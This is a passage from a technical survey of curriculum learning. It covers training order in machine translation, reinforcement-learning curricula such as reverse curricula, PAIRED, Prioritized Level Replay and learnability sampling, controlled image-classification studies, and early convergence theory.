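*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports a large benefit from hard examples when training translation models to use the correct technical terms. Training only on hard examples gave 89.9 percent term accuracy, compared with 78.7 percent for the same amount of easy data. Both sets had passed the same quality checks, so wrong labels were probably less of a problem than in raw web data. A mixture with 25 percent hard examples achieved 71 percent of the gain. A random sample also did better than the easy set, though not as well as the hard set, because the source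 text contained many hard sentences. General translation quality hardly changed, so the benefit was mostly limited to terminology, the skill that made the examples hard. In reinforcement learning, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) also reports gains of over 30 percentage points in some settings from training on hard rather than easy problems.

### Hard-first order in machine translation

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested order more directly. They divided about 150,000 pairs of German and English sentences from TED talks into five levels of difficulty, using sentence length, word rarity or another model's confidence in its translation. They then compared several schedules:

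- Default: start with the easiest level and add harder ones in turn.
- Reverse: start with the hardest level and add easier ones in turn.
- Boost: follow the default schedule, then add a second copy of the hardest level.
- Reduce: follow the default schedule, then repeatedly remove the easiest levels and put them back.

Each model kept training with all levels available, or with the boosted or reduced mixture, until its validation performance stopped improving. Some curricula reached this point sooner than ordinary training, with no loss of translation quality. But the results depended heavily on the difficulty score, the schedule and other settings such as the learning rate, and no strategy was clearly best.

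The default easy-first schedule did not consistently beat the reverse one across the difficulty scores Zhang and colleagues used. This suggests that learners don't need easy sentences first, but reversing the schedule also changes how much the model trains on each difficulty level, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The boost and reduce schedules train the model more on hard sentences, but only after it has seen every level. A gain from either could come from the extra training, its timing, or the easy start.

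## Curricula of start states, goals and environments in reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2024

A reinforcement learner learns nothing from a task it always fails, unlike a translation model, which can learn from even the hardest sentence because the sentence comes with a correct answer. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers dealt with this problem by changing the learner's start state, goal or environment.

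### Why sparse rewards call for a curriculum

Suppose a task requires 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only if all 20 are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), but if it starts one step before the goal, it succeeds half the time.

A trainer can therefore start the agent one step from the goal, wait until it has learned the last choice, and then move the start back by a step. Only one choice is new at each stage, so a success takes two attempts on average. If the agent remembers a choice after one success, it learns the whole task in about 40 attempts. If a wrong choice also ends the attempt, the agent makes about 230 choices in total, compared with about 2 million if it always starts at the beginning. For a task with N steps, the number of choices grows roughly with N² instead of 2ᴺ.

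Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained agents on a simulated task with sparse rewards. Training time grew exponentially with the number of steps when agents started at the beginning, but quadratically when their starting point moved gradually back from the goal. With sparse rewards, a curriculum can therefore determine whether an agent learns the task at all, whereas in supervised learning it often just saves some time in reaching a result that random order would also reach.

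### Starting near the goal and moving back

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) developed a method that needs only one example of the finished task. They used it to train a simulated robot arm to fit a ring over a peg, and to insert and turn a key. The arm got a reward only for completing the task. An arm rewarded instead for bringing the ring near the bottom of the peg learns to put the ring down beside the peg.

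The method works in rounds:

1. Begin with a list that contains one state in which the task is complete, such as the ring at the bottom of the peg.
2. From states on the list, make random movements for 50 time steps at a go, until there are 10,000 states. Pick 200 of them at random as new starting points.
3. Add 100 starting points from earlier rounds, so that the robot doesn't forget how to handle them.
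4. Train the robot from these points for a few updates, and record how often it succeeds from each.
5. Keep the points with a success rate between 10 and 90 percent as the new list, and go back to step 2.

Random movements always lead to physically possible states, whereas changing the arm's joint angles directly could place it inside the peg. The filter in step 5 removes points that the robot has mastered and points from which it almost never succeeds, so the next round of random movements begins from points where it succeeds only some of the time.

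Florensa and colleagues compared the reverse curriculum with training from starting points spread across the whole area around the goal. This baseline is close to random order because it includes some easy starts throughout training. It reached the goal in about 10 percent of tests with the ring and 2 percent with the key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. The reverse curriculum also succeeded from many distant starts. Without the filter, it learned more slowly but still beat the baseline. The test starts came from the same area as the training starts, so the experiment measured how many starting positions the robot could handle and did not test it on new tasks.

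The method depends on three assumptions. The trainer must be able to put the robot in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible with a real robot. The trainer must also know one state in which the task is complete. Finally, random movements must be able to lead from the goal to every starting point and back, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as breaking an egg.

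### Montezuma's Revenge

Salimans and Chen applied the same idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player crosses rooms full of hazards to collect keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent first practised from near the end of the recording. They moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts matched the recording's score from that point on.

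After 50 billion frames of training, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier result that Salimans and Chen list. They also tried using the demonstration without moving the start gradually, and found that the gradual movement was essential. On difficult games, moving the start on a fixed schedule worked less well than waiting for the agent to succeed.

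The agent had learned little more than a single route through a predictable game. When Salimans and Chen made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. Making 1 percent of its actions random reduced the average to 8,400. The method also failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where they could not find settings that worked through the full curriculum. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they couldn't repeat it to see how much the result varied. Other researchers have since used reverse curricula to train language models, starting them partway through a worked solution.

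### Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty

When a robot has to reach many different goals, such as any point in a maze, a trainer can keep the start fixed and make the goals harder. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), a neural network called Goal GAN proposes the goals. A second network learns which goals the robot currently reaches between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and Goal GAN learns to propose goals that the second network places in that range. Both networks train on new success rates after each round of practice. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds to prevent forgetting.

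A simulated four-legged robot learned to reach points throughout a U-shaped maze faster with Goal GAN than with goals drawn uniformly from the whole space, most of which it could not reach early in training. Only about 20 percent of Goal GAN's practice goals had the intended difficulty, but the robot learned almost as fast as one trained only on such goals, which took far more attempts to select. Results were about the same for any lower limit on success rate below 25 percent and any upper limit above 75 percent. This fits the broad peak in learning speed that Wilson and colleagues derived.

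In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second agent, Alice, sets tasks for the learner, Bob. Alice performs a task, and Bob must repeat or undo what she did. Alice gets more reward when Bob takes much longer than she did, so she does best with tasks that are quick for her but hard for him. Since Alice has done each task herself, Bob never faces an impossible one. Florensa and colleagues found that self-play beat uniform sampling on the four-legged robot but learned more slowly than Goal GAN. Their comparison did not count Alice's practice, which took as many attempts as Bob's. In a maze task from the reverse-curriculum study, Alice often got stuck and proposed poor starting points.

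Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets a learning signal from failures without choosing easier tasks. If a robot aims for point A and ends up at point B, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, and the robot learns something about reaching places in general. Hindsight replay only relabels past attempts, so Florensa and colleagues suggested combining it with Goal GAN, which chooses the goals to attempt next.

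### Widening the range of environments

An agent that masters one maze or one simulated hand may fail with another, so researchers also vary the environment and call each version a level. The simplest approach, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed range throughout training. It uses no curriculum, so it serves as the random-order baseline for the methods below.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the range grew as the agent improved. OpenAI trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, then used the result on a real hand. (Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn.) Training began with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. An algorithm called automatic domain randomization then widened the range of each physical property, such as friction or gravity, as follows:

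1. Fix one property at the upper or lower end of its current range, and draw the others at random from theirs.
2. Measure how well the hand performs, and repeat until there are enough results for that end of the range.
3. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

The hand solved a real cube after training only in simulation, on about 13,000 years of experience. Akkaya and colleagues report that their algorithm greatly improved transfer from simulation to reality. They suggest that an agent with memory, faced with more variety than it can memorize, learns to adapt to each environment while acting in it. If so, much of the benefit may come from the variety of environments at the end of training, and the gradual widening may mainly make that variety learnable.

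### PAIRED and the regret objective

A random generator can produce levels that are too simple to teach much. Placing maze walls at random, for example, rarely creates a long corridor. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails can instead build mazes with no path to the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level (the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less) and the agent's return.

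Nobody usually knows the best possible return, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The agent in training is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. Both attempt each level several times, and the regret estimate is

regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The hypothetical returns below show which levels the adversary is rewarded for building.

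| Level | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Regret estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze, just too hard for the protagonist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze, far too hard for the protagonist | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level, because the antagonist fails too. If agents get more reward for faster solutions, the adversary also gets more from the short maze than from the long one. It therefore gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve, which Dennis and colleagues compare to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels.

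Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three agents reach an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments. They tested the agents on human-designed mazes without further training. PAIRED's agents solved one large maze in 40 percent of trials and another in 18 percent. Agents trained against an adversary that was trained only to make them fail solved the first in 10 percent of trials and never solved the second. Agents trained on random levels solved neither. The differences between methods were much smaller on easier test levels.

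The PAIRED results are evidence that agents can transfer what they learn to unfamiliar levels, but not that the order of training levels helps by itself. The agents practised in corridors that looked like parts of the test mazes, and random placement almost never produces such corridors. Practising on the same levels in random order might also have helped.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Training an adversary adds a second learning problem that can be as hard as training the agent. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoids this by taking levels from an ordinary random generator and replaying more often the ones the agent seems likely to learn more from.

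As an agent plays, it predicts how much reward is still to come. PLR scores a level by the average size of the errors in these predictions. On a mastered level the agent expects to succeed and does, so the errors are small. They are also small on a hopeless level, where it expects to fail and does. Levels that it solves only sometimes produce the largest errors. Because a score goes out of date as the agent improves, PLR mixes two ways of choosing a level:

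P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale.

P_score gives more weight to levels with high scores, and P_stale gives more weight to levels that the agent has not played for a long time. With ρ = 0.1, a tenth of the weight goes to stale levels. Performance improved only when the method used both.

The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. For each game, the agent practised on 200 levels and then played 100 new ones. Scores were scaled so that the average return from uniform sampling was 100. PLR scored 128 on the new levels, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. A version of Matiisen and colleagues' learning-progress teacher scored 103. The best previous method, which alters the images the agent sees, scored 130, and combining it with PLR raised the score to 176.

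Jiang and colleagues also tested PLR on grid mazes whose difficulty they knew but did not give to the algorithm. The agent's practice still shifted from easier to harder mazes. On the harder set, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 mazes did better on new mazes than one trained on mazes sampled uniformly from all 4 billion or so.

PLR improved generalization with the same training levels and the same number of steps. It also used some levels far more often than others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. A fixed mixture with the same totals for each level would help, but an adaptive curriculum's totals aren't known in advance. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the levels change the agent's behaviour, which then changes the next levels. An experimenter would have to run the curriculum once, count how often it used each level, and then train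 a new agent on the same totals in random order.

ACCEL, one of the later methods built on PLR, makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, so that a useful maze can gradually grow more complex. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably to these replay methods, partly by rewarding its agents for more varied behaviour.

### Learnability and "No Regrets"

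Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, asked whether the scores in these methods find useful levels at all. They compared them with a learnability score that Tzannetos and colleagues had derived in 2023 for two simple learning problems. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p(1 − p).

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It has the same form as Chang and colleagues' uncertainty score, so it is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves half its attempts. Rutherford and colleagues explain it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room left for improvement, 1 − p. The formula also follows from a simple model in which one parameter θ sets the success rate through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope dp/dθ is p(1 − p), so a small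 increase in θ raises the success rate most when p is one half. The 85 percent rule gives a higher target success rate because it covers tasks with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time.

Most current methods estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One common estimate, MaxMC, subtracts the agent's predicted return from its best return so far on the level. If the agent can see only part of each maze and predicts 0.6 everywhere, any level on which it has ever earned the full return of 1 scores 0.4, whether it now solves the level every time or half the time. Rutherford and colleagues found this kind of failure in a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the robot could already solve.

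They also checked which levels each method had stored for practice, averaging the results over training. PVL in the table is another regret estimate, which counts only cases where the agent did better than it had predicted.

| Source of levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
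| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored were hardly more useful than random ones. Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, is simpler. After every 50 training updates, it tested the robot on 5,000 random levels, without training on them, and kept the 100 with the highest p(1 − p). The robot then trained only on those until the next selection.

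To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels. They found the levels on which each agent did worst, then tested it on those levels again so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. The results on grid mazes were similar. With four robots in the same space, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels, and Sampling for Learnability did better than all of them.

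The comparison was fair in most respects. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the basic learning settings for random levels and used the same ones for every method. In the single-robot test, they shortened the training for Sampling for Learnability to offset the time it took to select levels. In the four-robot test, they matched the number of updates instead, and a run of Sampling for Learnability took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. Some of its lead in that test could come from the extra computation.

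The results don't refute regret as an objective. When Rutherford and colleagues drew only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the single robot did about as well as it did with learnability scores. The 1 − p score failed when impossible levels were included, because they have p = 0 and so rank highest. PLR and ACCEL also improved when learnability replaced MaxMC, which again suggests that poor estimates of regret were the main problem.

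Much of the gain from the learnability score, p(1 − p), comes from leaving out levels that the agent always fails or always solves. The score's exact shape matters less. With a single robot, a score that peaked at a success rate of 60 percent did slightly better than one that peaked at 50 percent, though one that peaked at 99 percent did badly. Choosing evenly among all levels that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed was worse than using p(1 − p), but still beat the regret-based methods.

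Learnability can only be measured when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. It can also be misleading when outcomes depend on luck. A level decided by a coin flip would always keep the highest score, even though the agent could never get better at it. Rutherford and colleagues used only environments without such randomness. Their method also has to find useful levels among randomly generated ones, which may not work when useful levels are extremely rare.

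### Replies and later results

Later projects adopted the score or the method. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels using p(1 − p), and *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of research tasks for AI systems, bases its environment-design tasks on Sampling for Learnability. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats regret and success rate as the two main families of score and repeats the criticism that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse.

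Other researchers have tried to correct the regret estimates. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of the agent's error in predicting what will happen next in the environment, and another of how much practice on one level helps with others. Its agents solved more unfamiliar levels, including very large mazes, than agents trained with earlier methods. Removing either measure made the results worse. *SPADE* (2026) describes an earlier method, CENIE, that adds novelty to regret by favouring levels that take the agent into unfamiliar situations. Combining novelty with regret worked better than using regret alone.

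Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to a learned generator, which doesn't rely on finding good levels by chance. Their generator gets more frequent rewards while it builds a level, so it can more easily learn which choices made the level useful. Combined with a new regret estimate that is better at finding hard levels, it consistently beat existing methods, and its advantage grew with the size of the environment. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, aimed to reduce the number of levels that have to be tried. Their teacher bases new levels on a summary of what the agent can do, and learns partly from synthetic records of earlier teaching. It outperformed the baselines with fewer rounds of interaction between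 teacher and agent, which matters most where simulation is slow.

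## Controlled tests of ordering in image classification, 2019 to 2021

In the translation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whether easy examples should come first depended on the difficulty score and the learning rate. Two studies of image classification then tested order with stricter controls. Hacohen and Weinshall found that putting easy examples first made networks more accurate. Wu and colleagues searched many more schedules and found that this order usually made no difference.

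### Gains from a pretrained teacher

Hacohen and Weinshall scored difficulty in two ways. In transfer scoring, a network already trained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. A simpler classifier learns the new task from these lists, and the images it classifies most confidently count as easy. In self-taught scoring, the network trains on the task once without a curriculum, and its final confidence on each image determines the ranking. The same network then trains again from scratch with the curriculum.

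The main test trained a fairly small network on 2,500 CIFAR-100 images of five kinds of small mammal. Over 50 repetitions, networks trained with the curriculum learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than those trained in the ordinary way. Both kinds of difficulty score helped. Networks trained on a growing set of examples in random order did about as well as those trained in the ordinary way, so the gain came from the difficulty score and not from starting with a small set. Each condition had its own learning-rate search, with about the same number of settings tried in each.

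The curriculum also helped on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and on seven kinds of cat from ImageNet. With a larger network, the gains were smaller but still significant. Gains tended to be larger on harder tasks, perhaps because random batches from an easy task already contain plenty of easy images.

Most of the benefit came early in training. A single-step schedule, which draws first from only the easiest images and then from all of them, worked about as well as the staircase. But when Hacohen and Weinshall ranked images by the network's current loss, as in self-paced learning, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. They define an easy example as one that the best possible model fits well, even if the current model does not. They acknowledge that choosing examples by the current model's loss, whether low or high, can also work in some settings.

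### How easy examples could steepen the objective

Their theoretical argument uses this definition of "easy". Let uᵢ(θ) = e^(−Lᵢ(θ)), where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. With the usual loss, uᵢ is simply the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary training treats all N examples equally, so its objective is the average, U(θ). A curriculum draws example i with probability qᵢ, which changes the objective to

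U_q(θ) = Σ qᵢ · uᵢ(θ) = U(θ) + C(θ).

C(θ) is proportional to the covariance between qᵢ and uᵢ. It is large when the model does especially well on the examples the curriculum favours.

The argument assumes that the same parameters, θ*, maximize both U and C. They then also maximize the sum, so the curriculum leaves the optimum where it was. The lead of θ* over any other θ becomes

[U(θ*) − U(θ)] + [C(θ*) − C(θ)].

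The second bracket is never negative, so the lead stays the same or grows. In this sense, the curriculum makes the objective steeper.

The invented numbers below illustrate what the assumption excludes. The data consist of two easy examples and one hard example, and the curriculum currently samples only the two easy ones.

| Model | Probability of correct label (easy, easy, hard) | U | U_q | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
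| Best overall | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Weak | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Specialist in easy cases | 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The assumption holds if only the first two models are possible, and the best model's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4. Adding the specialist violates the assumption, and the curriculum then favours a model that fails completely on the hard example, much as Elman's network learned "or" when the trainer left out one case of XOR.

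Hacohen and Weinshall prove that the assumption holds for an ideal curriculum, in which qᵢ is proportional to uᵢ(θ*), if the variance of uᵢ across examples is the same for all plausible parameters. The specialist violates this condition because its results vary much more than those of the other two models. An ideal curriculum also requires knowing the best model in advance, so a pretrained teacher can only approximate it.

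Hacohen and Weinshall's argument is about the average of e^(−L), where L is the loss, but training normally minimizes the average of L, which can have a different optimum. Their measurements also only partly fit the idea that a curriculum reaches an unchanged optimum faster. Gradients from the easiest images varied much less than gradients from random ones, which could make early training more efficient. But the average gradient from the easiest images pointed in quite a different direction from the gradient for the whole dataset, which Hacohen and Weinshall take as a sign that the curriculum leads to a different local minimum.

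### The search by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues tested 180 pacing functions, combining six shapes, five starting fractions (from 0.25 to 80 percent of the data) and six lengths. The shortest schedules reached the full dataset after 1 percent of training, and the longest never reached it. The researchers ran each function with easy-first, hard-first and random order, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 1,620 runs per dataset. Each run trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. Including other experiments, the study trained over 25,000 models.

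The difficulty score came from networks trained on random subsets of the data. An image counted as easy if networks that had not trained on it usually predicted its label correctly.

Each schedule's result was an average of three runs, so Wu and colleagues averaged their 540 ordinary runs in groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. No schedule was significantly better than this baseline. Order made no visible difference either. Random order produced both the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Starting with all the data and removing examples over time did not help. Results were similar on FOOD-101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food.

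The difference in set-up is a more likely explanation for the earlier study's gains than the selection of lucky runs. Hacohen and Weinshall's clearest gains came from a small network with little data, and their transfer score brought in knowledge from ImageNet. The ResNet-50 was much larger, and its difficulty scores came from the dataset it was training on. Selection is unlikely because, for one of their larger networks, Hacohen and Weinshall had also repeated ordinary training as many times as they tried curriculum settings, and compared the curriculum with the best of those ordinary runs.

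Network size could affect how much a curriculum helps, because extra parameters may provide some of the same benefit. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, by Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, studies this interaction. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a network with many spare parameters is more likely to contain a smaller network whose starting weights happen to suit the task. The larger network may then need less guidance from the order of its examples.

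### Networks already learn in a similar order

Easy-first order may also add little because networks learn easy images first anyway. Wu and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified each CIFAR-10 image correctly. Across 142 combinations of network design and training method, networks in the same family learned the images in a broadly consistent order. The order differed more between convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image, and fully connected ones, which don't.

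Training in easy-first or random order barely changed the sequence in which the network learned these images, but hard-first order made it learn difficult images sooner. All three orders gave about the same final accuracy, so the learning sequence seems to matter little for the result.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found the same regularity on a larger scale. They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starts and counted how many classified each image correctly at each stage of training. For a typical image, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. If networks with 50 percent accuracy had learned independently, about half would have classified such an image correctly. In other tests, networks trained on separate parts of a dataset still learned the test images in almost the same order. More powerful architectures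 first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then learned others.

Gradient descent does not always produce this shared order. Hacohen and colleagues found that it disappeared on some artificial image sets and when they shuffled the labels. The order also depends on the learning algorithm. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the same real images in a different order.

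An individual difficulty ranking can still be unreliable. Kwok (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, advises on how to choose the scoring method, number of training runs and subset of examples to make rankings more consistent. Consistency may also affect how well a curriculum works. Rampp, Milling and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?*, found on CIFAR-10 and a set of sound recordings that more stable scores across random seeds were associated with better curriculum results.

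### Short training budgets

Easy-first order helped when Wu and colleagues cut training time drastically. It still gave no advantage at 17,600 steps, half the normal training length. It beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data), and by a larger margin at 352 steps (about one pass). Hard-first order did not help at either of these shorter lengths. At 352 steps, a training set that grew in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the easy-first gain there came from repeating a small pool of examples. Easy-first order also beat ordinary training on FOOD-101 with 1,480 steps, or five passes.

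Many of the best schedules for short training runs kept the pool of images small for much of the run. With so few updates, a network may do better by learning the easy images well than by seeing every image once or twice. Sorscher and colleagues' results on small datasets, where keeping the easiest examples worked best, are consistent with this.

### Noisy labels

The other exception was noisy data. Wu and colleagues randomly changed 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100 and recalculated the difficulty scores. Easy-first order beat hard-first order, random order and ordinary training by a large margin at every noise level. Easy-first order also did best on FOOD-101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with naturally occurring label errors, though they ran each schedule only once there.

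These gains probably come from leaving out bad examples rather than from the order of the examples. At 20 and 60 percent noise, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images throughout training, in effect keeping the easiest 80 and 40 percent. They never went on to the full dataset, so they don't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum. The capped loss behind self-paced learning also helps by leaving out bad examples.

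Methods that reweight examples can also help with human labelling errors. *Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning* (2025) reports good results for its own method on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled with some errors. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which curriculum methods usually needed careful tuning for each problem and none was best in every setting.

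### Beyond labelled photographs

Easy-first order did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every image in these experiments had a label, so even the hardest one produced a gradient. The result is therefore not evidence that a reinforcement learner with a sparse reward can do without easy tasks.

Photographs are also a poor test of compositional skills, in which hard problems are built from the same steps as easy ones. Solving a ten-step sum requires doing single steps, but identifying an unusual cat doesn't require identifying an ordinary one first. The test images resembled the training images, so the experiments did not measure performance on harder problems than those in training. Mordig and colleagues did test compositional problems, and found no consistent advantage for easy-first order in either supervised training or reinforcement learning.

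Wu and colleagues meant their short training runs to imitate the training of large text models, which rarely see the same text many times. The comparison is imperfect because an easy-first schedule in a 352-step run can repeat easy images and leave out the hardest, while reordering a single complete pass through a language model's data neither repeats nor omits any examples. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to tasks and training conditions unlike those they tested.

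### Later tests

The 2026 study *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with two smaller networks. Its staged schedules began with a fifth of the images and added another fifth every 20 epochs. The learning rate either fell steadily over the whole run or returned to a high value at the start of each stage. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

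| Schedule | ResNet-18, steady fall | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, steady fall | VGG-16, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.20 | 88.30 | 89.57 | 89.48 |
| Easy first | 86.13 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 88.75 |
| Random growing set | 84.44 | 87.30 | 88.05 | 89.01 |
| Hard first | 79.94 | 86.43 | 87.18 | 88.64 |

Ordinary training did best in every column, but the staged schedules may have included less training. If an epoch is one pass through the images currently available, the staged schedules had 60 percent as many updates as ordinary training. On ResNet-18, learning-rate restarts reduced the gap between easy-first and hard-first order from 6.2 points to 1.1, so most of the apparent harm from starting with hard images depended on the learning-rate schedule.

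With a fifth of the data, easy-first order led random order by 8.7 points at the end of the first stage, which fits the earlier finding on short budgets. The teacher that ranked the images had trained on the whole dataset, so the lead doesn't show that a curriculum reduces the need for labelled data. The ranking from a teacher trained on a tenth of the data barely separated easy images from hard ones.

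Many training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, which can carry the effects of one curriculum stage into the next. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points to a control that curriculum studies rarely include, which is to change the curriculum while holding those averages fixed, or the reverse. This could separate the effect of the averages from that of the examples.

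The order of training images can still matter when training is short and every schedule uses the same images equally often. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), networks classified CIFAR-10 images, each shown beside a second image meant to distract. In the easy half of the examples, the second image was plain black. Every schedule used each example once, with a constant learning rate. The network made fewer errors than with easy-first or hard-first order when it began with easy examples making up 35 percent of the training set, then saw all the hard examples, and ended with the remaining easy ones.

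## Proofs that order can matter, 2018 onward

Wu and colleagues showed that a curriculum made no difference on particular sets of photographs, but experiments like theirs can't settle when a curriculum would matter. Since 2018, theorists have studied that question using learning problems simple enough to analyze mathematically. They have proved that easy examples can speed up learning and can even make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable, but fewer of their results show that the easy examples have to come first.

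### Faster convergence on convex problems

In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) analysed linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. They measured an example's difficulty by how badly the best possible model fits it, as Hacohen and Weinshall did later. A hard example therefore behaves as if noise had moved its label up or down.

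With one input x and one weight, the proof takes a few lines. Let D be the distance between the current weight and the best one, and let Ψ be the size of the best model's error on the example. The proof assumes that this error is equally likely to be positive or negative. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the squared distance from D² to an average of

(1 − 2ηx²)² · D² + 4η²x²Ψ².

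The first term is progress towards the best weight, and it doesn't depend on difficulty. The second is the average harm from label noise. With x = 1, η = 0.1 and D = 1, an example with Ψ = 0 reduces the squared distance to 0.64, and one with Ψ = 1 reduces it to 0.68. An example with Ψ = 3 leaves it at 1, and harder ones push the weight away from the best weight on average. Weinshall and colleagues proved that expected progress falls as difficulty rises for any number of inputs.

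This result supports training on easy examples, but not moving on to hard ones. The harm term doesn't depend on D, so easy examples are better at every stage. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues similarly criticise the analysis for leaving out the effect of ordering within a dataset.

The theorem also concerns only the speed of training. The loss is convex, so a curriculum that ends on the full dataset converges to the same point as ordinary training. Weinshall and Amir extended the result to a common classification loss in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (2018), and for the same reason they analyzed only speed.

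Both papers also help explain why easy-first training and hard-example mining can each work. Among equally difficult examples, those with a higher current loss give faster progress if the steps are small and the data meet a technical condition. The extra loss comes from the learner's errors, which training can correct, not from noise. The ideal example is therefore easy for the best model but hard for the current one. Mindermann and colleagues use reducible loss to select such examples.

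An easy problem can also lead the learner in the wrong direction. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that a curriculum needs fewer steps in total if the solution to the easy problem is closer to the final solution than the starting parameters are, and if the easy problem is itself quicker to solve. Learning "or" before XOR could fail the first condition.

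### Why parity defeats gradient descent

Much of the later theory concerns parity, a problem in which the gradient provides almost no information about the solution. Each input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, so it is +1 if an even number of those k bits are −1. The learner has to find which k bits determine the label. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets.

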